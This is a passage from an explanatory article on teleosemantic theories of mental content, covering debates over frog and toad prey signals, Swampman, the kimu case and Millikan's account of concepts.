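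The same reply applies to Joan's belief that a cat is near her hens when the animal is a fox. The belief saves the hens, but it does not come to mean that a fox is there. Kingsbury accepts that the theory would have a problem if a mechanism produced false beliefs because they were false, without relying on other mechanisms that produce true ones.

The reply depends on a large system of beliefs, most of which need not be useful when false, so it helps less with a simple signal such as a beaver's splash. The splash cannot have been false on the occasions that explain why beavers dive, because those occasions determine what it means. Mendelovici objects that such theories leave no room for a representation that is useful because it is consistently wrong, and this objection therefore still applies to simple signals.

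A true representation can also come from a process that has gone wrong. Suppose a branch frightens a beaver into splashing just as a wolf reaches the pond. The splash is true, and the other beavers escape. Ryder and colleagues describe a similar case from Millikan, in which someone infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. Millikan uses the case to argue against theories on which the function of representations is to carry information. The belief does not carry information about where Dennett is, but anyone who acts on it will find him.

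### Describing and directing at once

A shopping list can direct someone to buy certain things, or it can record what she has already bought. Millikan takes this example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and argues that some representations direct and record at the same time. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

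When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to the spot. The call directs the chicks to come and eat, because its function is to produce that behaviour. It also describes the spot as having food, because coming benefits the chicks only if there is food there. The two contents can fail separately. The description is false if there is no food. If there is food but the chicks stay where they are, the description is true but they have not done what the call directs.

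A pushmi-pullyu representation is simpler than a belief combined with a desire. A chick that believed there was food nearby would also need a desire to eat, and would have to combine the two to work out what to do. Millikan supposes that the hen's call leads the chick straight to action. She therefore expects separate beliefs and desires to have evolved later, when animals became able to store facts they had no immediate use for and goals they did not yet know how to reach.

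The beaver's splash and the bee's dance also describe and direct. There is evidence that a bee watching a dance first marks the position of the nectar on an inner map. Millikan thinks this mark is also a pushmi-pullyu representation if the bee only ever uses it to fly there. People may have such representations too. Someone's intention to visit her sister on Friday directs her to go and describes her future, so that she can avoid making other plans for that day. Millikan also finds examples in language. When a chair announces that a meeting is adjourned, the announcement makes people leave and lets them know what everyone else will do.

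On this theory, even the eyelid reflex in Perruchet's experiments might involve a state that can be false. The blink itself cannot be false, but suppose an inner signal triggers it, and such signals helped protect people's eyes when something was about to hit them. The signal would then mean roughly that something is about to hit the eye and that the lid should close. Its descriptive part would be false if no puff of air came. If so, a state with the right kind of history and use can be correct or mistaken without having the structure of a sentence.

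### Why the splash is not about oxygen

Beavers need oxygen and gravity to escape from a wolf. If the content of the splash includes everything that had to be in place for earlier beavers to escape, the splash seems to mean that there is danger, enough oxygen and suitable gravity.

Ryder and colleagues answer that the mapping rule excludes oxygen, because the time and place of a splash vary with the time and place of danger but not with the presence of oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea and Karl Bergman give a related answer on Millikan's behalf, counting only conditions that are specific to the representation. This excludes anything that is needed and Normally present even when the representation is absent, such as the oxygen beavers need whether or not one of them has just splashed.

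This reply works for oxygen and gravity, but some conditions are needed only when there is danger. Diving saves a beaver only from a predator that cannot catch it under water. That condition is specific to the splash, so the reply still allows the splash to mean that there is danger from a predator that cannot catch a diving beaver. Millikan seems to prefer a different answer to the oxygen problem, which she also uses against the objection that her theory makes contents too specific.

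### Infected flies and nearby crows

Eating a fly doesn't help a frog if the fly carries a fatal infection or a crow is close enough to eat the frog. On the occasions that explain why frogs have their prey-catching system, the food was not infected and no crow interfered. Karen Neander argued in 1995 that Millikan's theory therefore gives the frog's signal an absurdly long content, such as "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby".

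Millikan replies that the system that produces a signal also limits its content. For the frog's signal to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby," the frog's visual system would need the function of making signals that correspond to that condition. It could have that function only if it responded to signs of infection and of crows, and it does not encounter such signs. The signal's content is therefore just food.

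Martínez argues in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that this reply fails. He examines a similar case in which a male hoverfly chases anything whose shadow crosses his eye in the right way. A chase can lead to offspring only if the other insect is a fertile female. Millikan says that the signal carries information about females but not about fertility, because the male cannot tell fertile females from infertile ones.

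Suppose 1,000 shadows cross a male hoverfly's eye, and 200 of them come from other hoverflies. Of these hoverflies, 100 are male and 100 are female, and 90 of the females are fertile. His signal occurs for all the females, 20 of the males and 80 other things.

| Group | What might be there | Chance in the whole group | Chance when the signal occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females | A fertile female | 0.90 | 0.90 |
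| Hoverflies | A female | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Hoverflies | A fertile female | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Millikan relies on two comparisons. Among females, the signal makes no difference to the chance that the insect is fertile, but among hoverflies, it makes it more likely that the insect is female. Martínez points out that, among hoverflies, the signal also makes it more likely that the insect is a fertile female, because most females are fertile. He sees no principled reason to count the comparison for females and ignore the one for fertile females.

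In correspondence with Martínez, Millikan suggested that she could accept "fertile female" as the content and stop there. Martínez replied that the same reasoning leads to more specific contents. If most fertile females survive long enough to reproduce, the signal also makes it more likely that there is a fertile female that will survive long enough to reproduce. The series of contents must end somewhere, but he thinks it ends well beyond any plausible content, and perhaps at no definite point.

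Millikan's first comparison would also cause trouble for her reading of the frog. The frog cannot tell food from pellets among small, dark, moving things, so its signal does not change the chance that one of them is food. If that is enough to exclude fertility from what the hoverfly's signal represents, it seems to exclude food from what the frog's signal represents. Millikan needs a reason to compare the frog's food with everything in its surroundings, but the hoverfly's fertile females only with other females.

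Bergman responds differently in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* He argues that some representations may have no single exact content, and that accepting this would be no more disastrous than accepting that many words are vague. This is easier to accept for a frog's representations than for Joan's belief that a cat is at the door, which seems definitely false when the animal is a fox.

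## Which content a function fixes, and whether history matters

On Millikan's theory, a frog's prey signal means that food is there. Other philosophers who derive content from natural selection disagree, because what the signal did for earlier frogs can be described in at least three ways. It helped them catch small dark moving things, which were often flies, and the flies were food. If content depends on what the signal did for those frogs, it could mean that a small dark moving thing is there, that a fly is there, or that food is there.

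| Possible content | A fly passes | An edible beetle passes | A pellet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small dark moving thing is there | true | true | true |
| A fly is there | true | false | false |
| Frog food is there | true | true | false |

So whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake depends on which content the theory selects.

In 1990, Jerry Fodor pressed this problem by imagining a place where every fly is a small dark moving thing and vice versa. Snapping at flies there would be exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, so he argued that selection could not favour either description over the other.

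The problem also arises without this coincidence. Neander's example is a population of antelopes whose haemoglobin changed shape. The new shape took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health. All of these effects help explain why the new shape spread, and any of them could count as its function.

Bergman describes a similar series for the frog, which tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. Neander calls contents near the start of such a series "low" and those near the end "high". Martínez points out that low contents make the signal true more often, while high contents make a true signal more valuable. Suppose the signal occurs 100 times, always for a small dark moving thing, and 70 of these things are meals worth 10 units each. With the low content, the signal is true 100 times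 and worth an average of 7 units each time. With the high content, it is true 70 times and worth 10 units each time. The frog gains 700 units either way, so the benefit alone favours neither content.

### Neander's answer and the toad experiments

Neander thinks a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it was selected to respond to. For her, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, but a thing's nutritional value has no effect on it. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so the frog's perceptual state represents that something small, dark and moving is there.

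The visual system also responds to the light a fly reflects. Neander excludes the light from the content because responding to it was a means of responding to the fly, not the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics doubt this addition is consistent with her basic idea, and Schulte argues it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell.

Neander supports her view with research on toads, which catch prey in much the same way as frogs. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, compared toads' behaviour with the activity of cells in their visual systems. In the behavioural tests, they moved a black shape around each of 20 toads at a constant speed, 7 centimetres from its eye, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards it. The shape began as a square with sides of 2.5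 millimetres. They then made it two, four, eight or ten times longer, either along its direction of movement, like a crawling worm, or across it, which they called "antiworm-like".

The toads preferred worm-like stripes to antiworm-like stripes of the same size, and they turned towards antiworm-like stripes less often the longer the stripes were. The researchers also recorded from single cells in paralysed toads and calculated the correlation between each cell type's response to the stripes and the toads' behaviour, with 1 being a perfect match.

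| Type of cell | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation for worm-like stripes | Correlation for antiworm-like stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Thalamus and pretectum | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | Optic tectum | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | Optic tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The T5(2) cells, in a part of the midbrain that maps the visual field, matched the behaviour best. Each correlation rests on only five stripe lengths, so the small advantage over R2 cells is weak evidence by itself. Recordings from freely moving toads give stronger support. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert reports that a T5(2) cell fired rapidly at a worm-like stripe shortly before the toad turned towards it. When the same stripe moved in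 the antiworm position, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. After the researchers destroyed the pretectal thalamus, which normally inhibits these cells, neither the cells nor the toads responded differently to the two positions. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains T5(2) cells also triggered prey-catching, as if the toads had seen prey.

Neander concludes that activity in a T5(2) cell means that something worm-like is moving at a certain place. Frances Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, thinks this evidence should settle the dispute among those who base content on functions. "Toad food" describes the cells' responses badly, because food that doesn't look like a moving worm doesn't activate them.

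Ewert prefers to call the cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors because they also respond to objects that are not worm-like. But he counts as prey any shape that toads treat as prey, including the black stripes he used. His choice of name therefore does not show that the cells represent food, which is Millikan's view.

On Millikan's account, the toad's signal means food, just as the frog's does. The two theories agree about some cases and disagree about others.

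| What the toad turns towards | Neander's content: a worm-like moving thing | Millikan's content: food |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy toad turns towards a crawling worm | correct | correct |
| A healthy toad turns towards a stripe moving like a worm | correct | mistaken |
| A toad with a damaged thalamus turns towards an antiworm-like stripe | mistaken | mistaken |
| A toad with a damaged thalamus turns towards a real worm that someone holds upright and moves sideways | mistaken | correct |

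Neander thinks it strange to say that a healthy animal has made an error when its visual system is working as it should. People can make mistakes without malfunctioning, but she thinks this is because they learn and make inferences, whereas a frog's reaction is probably built in. David Papineau, who wrote *Teleosemantics*, rejects her assumption because he thinks a healthy animal's visual system can fail to perform its function simply because the surroundings are unhelpful, as when a speck of mud flies past a frog.

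Neander also argues that the contents she assigns fit the science of vision better. Scientists usually explain vision as representing the surface features of things before deeper properties such as being food. A theory on which the toad's visual system represents only food would leave out the earlier stage. This is a good reason to think that some state in the toad represents shape and movement, but a later state could still represent food.

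Her theory covers only perception, so it does not explain what Joan's concept of a cat applies to. It would need changes to apply to every thought, because people can think about tomorrow even though tomorrow does not cause those thoughts.

Egan's main objection is that natural selection plays no part in explaining how the toad recognises prey. Scientists have to find out what makes T5(2) cells fire and what their firing does before they can work out what selection favoured the cells for, and by then they have already explained the toad's ability. Egan also thinks that calling the cells' activity a representation is just a convenient way to describe this causal process, though she accepts that it lets us say a toad misrepresents something when the wrong stimulus sets off a cell. But if everything worth explaining about the toad is causal, the experiments show what its cells respond to without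 showing that selection gives those responses a content.

### Papineau on desires and their satisfaction

For creatures that have desires, Papineau explains the content of desires first and uses it to explain the content of beliefs. He takes a desire's content to be the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. The desire may have this purpose because the effect helped the person's ancestors to reproduce, or because it rewarded her earlier in life. A belief's content is then, roughly, the condition under which acting on the belief is guaranteed to satisfy the desire. If someone wants food and goes to the fridge because of a belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because food being there would make her trip successful.

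A desire for food has many effects, including eating, absorbing nutrients and staying alive. Papineau chooses between them by appealing to a part's specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have within a larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. If the blood then carries too little oxygen, the problem may be in the lungs. Likewise, the desire for water has performed its specific function once the person has drunk some, even if her stomach is not working properly.

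Frogs probably don't have desires that draw on a common store of beliefs. Damage to a frog's visual system can affect prey-catching and obstacle avoidance separately, which suggests that each ability uses its own information. Papineau therefore applies the idea of specific functions to the prey-catching system. Its specific function is to catch flying insects, since other systems swallow and digest them. On his view, the signal means that a flying insect is in a certain direction, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken.

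Bergman doubts that this gives a unique answer. He asks why the system's job is to catch flying insects rather than only non-poisonous ones. No other part of the frog ensures that the insects it catches aren't poisonous, so Papineau cannot assign that job to another system as he does with swallowing.

Papineau's account of beliefs and desires also has difficulties. Someone may want to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, though such a desire has never helped or rewarded anybody. Papineau could reply that people form new desires by recombining concepts that already have contents, but he would need to explain this in detail. People also rarely act on a single belief. The person who goes to the fridge also has beliefs about where it is and whether she can walk there. Papineau proposes starting with the conditions under which a whole set of beliefs would lead to success, then comparing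 different sets to find what each belief contributes. But even if all her beliefs are true, her success may depend on things she has no beliefs about, such as gravity.

Some beliefs may also be useful because they are false. Papineau supposes that most people overestimate their social standing, and that this helps them by making them more enterprising. He replies that such a belief has two functions, just as large earlobes may help an animal both hear and control its temperature. One function is to raise the person's confidence, and the other is to guide her towards whatever she wants. If she enters a popularity contest to win $100, the belief will help her get the money only if she really is popular. This second function determines the belief's content, so the belief can be false and still good for her.

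### Shea on functions that evolution, learning or survival can establish

Shea's (2018) theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* does not require separate producers and consumers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts with outcomes, such as actions and their results, that a system brings about in response to several kinds of input and in a range of conditions. He calls these outcomes robust. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it.

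Something must also have stabilised the outcome. Natural selection or learning can do this, as in Millikan's theory, but an outcome can also be stabilised by having helped this particular individual survive. Shea also accepts functions that come from a designer.

Lastly, the system's inner parts must be related to its surroundings in ways the system can use. Suppose a rat has learned to reach food from different places in a maze. One of its brain cells may fire mainly when the rat is near a wall, which is a correlation. The relations among a group of cells may also match the distances between places in the maze, which is a structural correspondence. If the rat uses these relations to find the food, they help explain what its inner states represent.

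This requirement lets Shea agree with Neander that an inner state's correlations matter and with Millikan that what the state helps to achieve matters. Some critics think his conditions are too easy to meet, and the plant illustrates their worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his theory may share the problem of overly specific contents, since the rat's success also depends on the food not being poisonous.

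### Bergman on accepting more than one content

Bergman thinks there may be no right answer about what the frog's signal represents. Philosophers who agree that content comes from functions still disagree about what a good theory should say about this case. He argues that the best explanation for their disagreement is that the signal has no single content.

A theory may give a state several candidate contents, which Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls its indeterminacy profile. The profile still limits what the state could represent. Suppose the profile of the frog's signal contains "small dark moving thing", "fly" and "frog food". The signal is correct on all three if a fly sets it off, and false on all three if an electrode sets it off when nothing is there. There is no single verdict only in cases such as the pellet, where the signal is correct on some candidates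 and false on others.

Bergman judges a theory of content by two standards. It should account for the contents that people ordinarily attribute, including their disagreements. The contents it assigns should also allow for mistakes, make sense of behaviour and give us information about the creature's surroundings, as people expect. He argues that a theory that leaves several candidate contents can meet both standards. In his earlier paper he defended such theories by comparing the frog's signal to a vague word, but he now thinks that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. His defence therefore depends more on whether a theory meets the two standards.

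He also argues that human beliefs can have definite contents even if a frog's signals don't, because people use beliefs in inferences. Joan can use her belief that a cat is at the door to decide whether to put food out, to conclude that it isn't in the shed, or to tell a neighbour who has lost one. The content "small furry thing" would fit only some of these uses.

### The kimu

Paul Pietroski published an objection in 1992 aimed mainly at theories like Millikan's. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, which live near predators called snorf. One kimu is born with a mutation that puts its brain into a new state, B, whenever it sees something red. It enjoys this state, so each morning it climbs the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the kimu on the hill survives, and its descendants inherit the mutation. Seeing red never helps them in any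 other way.

Pietroski thinks that B obviously means that something red is there. But B helped earlier kimu only when it led them away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory it means roughly that there are no snorf there. The kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Pietroski says that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join the crowd.

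Millikan accepts that B is about the absence of snorf. She distinguishes what a state represents from the properties that cause it, and thinks a tortoise can represent something as food even though being nutritious is invisible. On her view, a kimu that approaches the flag has made a fatal mistake about snorf, while on Pietroski's it has correctly seen something red and knows nothing about the danger. Both views predict that the kimu will walk up to the flag, so observing this behavior would not show which is right.

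Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red is. But people climb hills for the view, and the kimu enjoy looking at red things. Neander's theory avoids this dispute. The kimu's visual system responds to red and cannot detect the absence of snorf, so on her theory B means red.

Papineau thinks the story mixes up two kinds of creature. If B only makes the kimu go somewhere safe, he finds it natural to say that B is about safety. If the kimu can also use B to find apples or avoid blood, then B has to correspond to red for all these activities to succeed, and his theory could also say that B means red. Pietroski describes the simpler creature, but we may be imagining the more complex one when we agree with him. This diagnosis is plausible, although someone could still think that even the simpler kimu sees red.

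### Swampman

Unlike the kimu, whose history is odd, Swampman has no history. Donald Davidson introduced him in 1987 as a possible objection to his own theory, which also made content depend on the past. In Papineau's version, lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the matter there forms an exact copy of a human being. In Davidson's original, the copy is of Davidson himself. It walks, talks and answers questions as he would, and his friends do not notice the difference.

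Neither natural selection nor learning produced Swampman's brain, so on the standard theories its parts have no functions and its states have no contents. If Swampman looked at a small fox and said "There's a cat", he would be neither right nor wrong. Many people find this very hard to believe.

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no thoughts. Papineau compares their position to the discovery that whales are not fish, in which a better theory replaced a natural way of classifying animals. Neander adds that, in nature, complex organs that look as if they have a purpose always result from a process such as selection. We are therefore used to inferring functions from appearances, and we keep doing so in an imaginary case where the inference fails.

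Consciousness makes this position harder to defend. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the body, Swampman would have the same experience of red as Davidson. It would presumably seem to him that something red was there, so his experience appears to have content. Dretske denies that consciousness depends only on the present state of the body, while Neander and Papineau hold that a conscious being could have experiences without representing anything.

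Papineau's main reply is that Swampman is not evidence about real minds, because he does not exist. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O by studying actual water, and being able to imagine water made of something else is no objection to their finding. Similarly, Papineau thinks that in the actual world, having content consists in having a certain history of selection. Swampman might well have thoughts if he existed, and Papineau accepts that the theory would then be false.

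Some critics reply that some real cases are similar enough to Swampman to pose a problem. Schulte argues that even the possibility of a Swampman with thoughts is a problem for anyone who wants to explain what content is. If having content is the same thing as having a certain history, it seems nothing could have the content without the history. Millikan and Neander avoid this problem because they hold that a Swampman with thoughts is impossible.

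A different response is to base content on how a creature works now. Papineau explains the appeal with an example. If someone believes that there are lobsters in a bay, she will set her traps there, and if her belief is true, she will catch lobsters. The truth of her belief helps to explain her success, and it would explain Swampman's success just as well. Papineau answers that all the representing creatures we know of have a history of selection, and that investigators need to consider it to understand how a creature's parts work together. Ignoring that history, he suggests, is like defining a watch without mentioning that anybody designed it to tell the time, which is possible but gains nothing. He admits, however, that an investigator could in principle understand such a system without its history. His answer shows that history is a useful guide to content more clearly than it shows that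 content depends on history.

Shea's theory offers a partial compromise. Swampman would start with no functions, and so no contents, but if he found food and it kept him alive, that success could begin to stabilise some functions. He would then acquire contents gradually.

### What happens to malfunction without history

A theory that defines functions by present organisation has to allow for malfunction. If functions are just present dispositions, a heart too diseased to pump is not malfunctioning.

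Bence Nanay and Gualtiero Piccinini have proposed theories of content that try to avoid this result. On Nanay's theory, roughly, a part has the function of doing something if doing it would help the organism survive and reproduce. On Piccinini's, a part's function is the contribution that parts of its kind regularly make to an organism's goals, such as survival.

| What a heart's function depends on | A person's heart that can no longer pump | Swampman's healthy heart |
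|---|---|---|
| What selection favoured hearts for doing | It should pump, so it is malfunctioning | It has no function |
| What this heart is now disposed to do | Pumping is not its function, so it is not malfunctioning | Its function may be to pump |
| What would help if the heart did it (Nanay) | It should pump, so it is malfunctioning | Its function is to pump |
| What hearts regularly contribute in a population (Piccinini) | It should pump, so it is malfunctioning | Its function is to pump if he belongs with other people |

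Nanay's theory allows for malfunction, but as roughly stated it gives parts too many functions. It would help people if their hearts could also fight infections, yet a heart that only pumps blood is not defective, so the theory has to limit which possible benefits count. Piccinini compares a heart with others in a population, which explains why one damaged heart is defective. But if everyone's heart became damaged at once, pumping would no longer be what hearts regularly did. Piccinini can answer that the population may include people who lived in the past, though this brings some history back into the theory. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* proposes another alternative to theories based on evolution or learning, designed for the view that minds work by making predictions.

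A theory that explains malfunction does not necessarily explain mistakes, because a healthy creature can be wrong. Suppose Swampman's inner state fires for every cat and for small foxes at dusk, just as Joan's does. If the state's function is to do whatever it is now disposed to do, the disjunction problem returns, and Swampman could be right about the fox. To count his response as an error, the theory must identify something in his present organisation that favours cats, such as what he does next with the animal and whether that succeeds.

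Egan thinks cognitive science already has a standard of error that does not depend on history. If a device adds numbers, its physical states can be matched to numbers, and it should reach the state for 100 after the states for 57 and 43. If it reaches the state for 99 instead, it has made a mistake, whatever its origin. But the same device could be correctly computing a different mathematical function, one that matches addition except that it gives 99 for that pair. Its output is a mistake only if the device is an adder. In Egan's account, a theorist calls it an adder because adding explains what it usually succeeds in doing, so the standard depends on which of its results count as successes.

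## Concepts as ways of tracking things and as models of them

Millikan's rule for mapping beliefs onto the world assumes that Joan's concept of a cat already covers cats but not foxes. To explain how it came to do so, Millikan starts with what concepts are useful for.

### What carries over from one encounter to the next

If Joan learns that one cat eats fish, she can expect the next cat to eat fish too, but learning that one cat is black gives her no reason to expect the next one to be black. Millikan calls something a "substance" if people can learn from one encounter with it what to expect in others, and if something in nature explains why what they learned still holds.

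| Substance | What carries over | What does not | Why it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats (a real kind) | They eat fish | This one is black | Cats inherit their genes from other cats |
| Ice (a stuff) | It is slippery | This piece is a cube | All ice has the same inner structure |
| Xavier (an individual) | He knows Greek | He is asleep | Xavier today developed from Xavier yesterday |

Most of these lessons are only probable. Some cats dislike fish, and a stroke could erase Xavier's Greek. Many combinations of properties are not substances. There is nothing to find out about opaque liquids, for instance, beyond what is true of opaque things and of liquids.

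Chairs resemble each other because human bodies have similar proportions and because people copy designs. Doctors behave alike partly because they have had similar training. Millikan therefore counts chairs and doctors as real kinds too.

On Millikan's view, something belongs to a kind only if it resembles the other members for the same reason that they resemble each other. A small fox has fur and triangular ears, as cats do, but it inherited them from foxes, so it is not a cat. It would still be a fox even if Joan and all her neighbours had always called it a cat.

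### Recognising the same thing again

Most of a thing's properties are hidden most of the time. Joan cannot tell that sugar is sweet until she tastes it, or that a cat scratches until she disturbs it. So she needs to remember what she has learned. But her memory is useful only if she can recognize the same thing when she meets it again, even though it may look or sound different.

Millikan gives the example of a hungry person who knows that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the fridge. These facts will help her only if she grasps that they are about the same stuff, rather than storing them under separate mental labels that she never connects.

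For Millikan, having a concept of a substance means being able to recognise it again, so that one can collect information about it to use later. This ability is fallible. Someone who is good at recognising cats will sometimes get one wrong, just as a skilled walker sometimes trips. People recognise members of their family by their faces, voices, footsteps and handwriting. None of these methods defines the person or works every time, but someone who tried never to make a mistake would hardly ever recognise anybody.

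The ability also includes some idea of what can be learned about a thing. One can ask about a person's height but not gold's, and about the melting point of gold but not of chairs. Millikan uses the term "substance template" for a broad category with its own set of questions that can be asked about its members. "Animal" is an example, since anyone who knows that dormice are animals can ask what they eat.

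The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a commentary on Millikan's paper, objected to her suggestion that early concepts of individuals, stuffs and kinds all have the same structure. A baby who sees one Mickey Mouse doll go behind a screen and then another is surprised to find one or three dolls there instead of two. Babies are also surprised if a solid object vanishes behind a screen, but not if a heap of sand does. They seem to distinguish objects from stuffs, and one member of a kind from another, before they can talk. Millikan accepts that people may have inborn ways of tracking different sorts of thing, but holds that these all have the same purpose. Bloom's evidence is a good reason to doubt that babies think of mice and milk in the same way, but it does not bear on what makes a concept a concept of mice.

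### What a concept was tuned to

According to Millikan, Joan's concept of a cat covers what she has been tracking and gathering information about, and what has made her as good at recognising it as she now is. If a concept is a fallible ability, it cannot simply cover whatever she would accept as a cat. What it covers also depends on the biological function of the inborn mechanisms that tune people's concepts. That function is to connect concepts to real substances, because people can make successful predictions only about things whose properties carry over from one encounter to the next.

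Natural selection could not have prepared anyone to recognise one particular neighbour, but a learned ability can get its purpose from the inherited mechanism that produces it, as the chameleon's new pattern does. *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas* (Papineau and Shea, 2002), a review of Millikan's book on concepts, gives the example of an inherited mechanism for learning faces. When someone uses it to learn a neighbour's face, the resulting ability has the purpose of recognising that neighbour.

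Joan's case works in the same way. Most of what she knows about cats, such as that they purr and use the cat flap, came from the eight cats among the ten animals she met, and those cats also made her better at recognising others. Her concept is therefore a concept of cats, and she is mistaken when she takes a fox for a cat, even in full daylight. The pointed muzzles and thick tails in her record are misleading signs of a cat, and do not extend her concept to foxes.

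Suppose instead that five of the ten had been foxes. Neither kind would be the main source of Joan's information, so her concept would be equivocal. Millikan doesn't say how many foxes it would take. She compares the question to asking how malformed a heart can be before it stops being a heart, which biologists don't need to answer. The comparison is reasonable, but accepting it means that, for some learning histories, there is no definite answer to whether Joan is mistaken when she calls a fox a cat.

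People can also mix up two individuals. Suppose Joan has met twin sisters, Ann and Beth, and thinks they are one woman. Ann said she was a nurse, and Beth said she was allergic to cats, so Joan concludes that she knows a nurse with a cat allergy. Both sisters told the truth, but Joan's conclusion may not be true of either. She wouldn't find the mistake by checking her memory, however carefully, but she would if she saw the twins together. Millikan thinks Joan could then separate them in her mind without finding a set of features that defines each one.

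Papineau and Shea distinguish this confusion from other ways a concept can fail. Someone may apply a concept of one thing to another, as Joan does at dusk. She may have something that seems to be a concept but tracks nothing real. Or she may have two concepts of the same thing without knowing it, as she would if she never realised that the woman she sees at the bus stop is the one who phones her about work. A list of the features Joan has stored would not distinguish these cases, because they differ in where the information came from.

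### Hearing about a thing as a way of tracking it

Many people have concepts of things they have never encountered. Millikan explains this by treating language as another way of perceiving the world. Rain feels a certain way on the skin and sounds a certain way on a roof. When it falls on English speakers, she suggests, it can also sound like "Hey, guys, it's raining!" Listeners who understand the sentence pick up information about the rain, much as they would by looking out of the window.

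Millikan supports this comparison with experiments that Daniel Gilbert reviewed in 1993. The experiments suggest that people automatically believe what they hear unless they make a mental effort not to. People believe it more readily when they are also doing something else, such as counting backwards in threes. Sentences are false far more often than people misperceive what they see, but Millikan sees this as a difference in reliability, since every way of recognising things sometimes fails.

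She gives the example of African dormice. Someone who has never heard of them gets a concept of them just by reading the name. The reader can now wonder what they are like, and knows which questions to ask because the name indicates that they are animals. The reader can store later information in the same place. Papineau and Shea point out that, unlike Putnam's account of "elm", this does not depend on experts who can identify dormice especially well. But dormice must have played a part somewhere in the history of the concept. If everyone had only ever heard the word from someone else, the concept could not have the purpose of tracking dormice.

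The psychologist Josef Perner found it hard to believe that a word could be enough for a concept. Millikan replied that concepts improve by degrees, and that there is no moment when one becomes genuine. But she does require the person to know roughly what sort of thing the word names, as well as its sound. In Keil's example, a man cannot tell what sort of thing pyrosomes are, so he does not know what questions to ask about them. On Millikan's account, he does not yet have the concept.

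### Helium and magnetic fields

Scientists have concepts of things that nobody can perceive directly. Burnston (2009), in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, argues that Millikan's theory does not work for these concepts, although Millikan intends it to cover them. People can recognise helium because it makes balloons rise, makes anyone who inhales it dizzy, and boils at a certain temperature. Burnston asks why someone who has learned these signs has a concept of helium rather than of whatever produces them.

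The difference matters because another substance could produce the same signs. Boiling points change with air pressure, so another substance at a different altitude might give the thermometer reading that someone associates with helium. If her concept covers whatever produces the reading, it covers that substance too, and she is not mistaken when she calls it helium. The descriptivism that Millikan rejects would then be true of this concept.

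Burnston contrasts helium with quail. Someone may learn to recognise quail by their tracks, but people can connect the tracks with the birds because they have also seen quail making them. Nobody has seen a magnetic field move a compass needle in the way people see a quail leave footprints. Millikan usually settles what a representation is about by asking what its consumer needs, but no part of the brain evolved to use thoughts about helium.

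Burnston considers several replies. One is that a chemist's knowledge that boiling points vary with altitude could help her rule out the other substance. He objects that this knowledge consists of further theoretical beliefs, so appealing to it explains the content of one concept by the content of others. More experience would not help either, he argues, because it would only add more signs to the list. He concludes that Millikan's theory covers fewer concepts than she hoped.

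The objection depends on a sharp contrast between helium and quail, which is open to question. People recognise quail by signs too, such as patterns of light and sound. Burnston accepts that the concept is about the bird and not the light, because the mechanisms that form concepts have the function of recognising things in the surroundings. If their function is more specifically to find substances, the same reasoning implies that the concept of helium is about helium and not about balloons and thermometers, since a list of signs is not a substance. Whether they have this more specific function depends partly on how the brain learns.

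### Beliefs about why features go together

On the explanation-based view, a concept consists partly of explanatory beliefs, such as a chemist's beliefs about why helium balloons rise. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, takes an example from Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin. Someone who sees a man jump into a swimming pool with his clothes on may conclude that he is drunk. The observer's knowledge about alcohol explains the jump, even though hardly anyone would list jumping into pools fully dressed as a typical feature of drunk people.

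Frank Keil tested beliefs of this kind by telling children stories in which one thing turned into another. JoVE, which publishes video demonstrations of experiments, describes a story in which a raccoon gradually came to look exactly like a skunk, with black fur and a white stripe, and implanted glands made it smell like one. Keil asked the children whether the animal was now a raccoon or a skunk. In another story, a tyre became a shoe.

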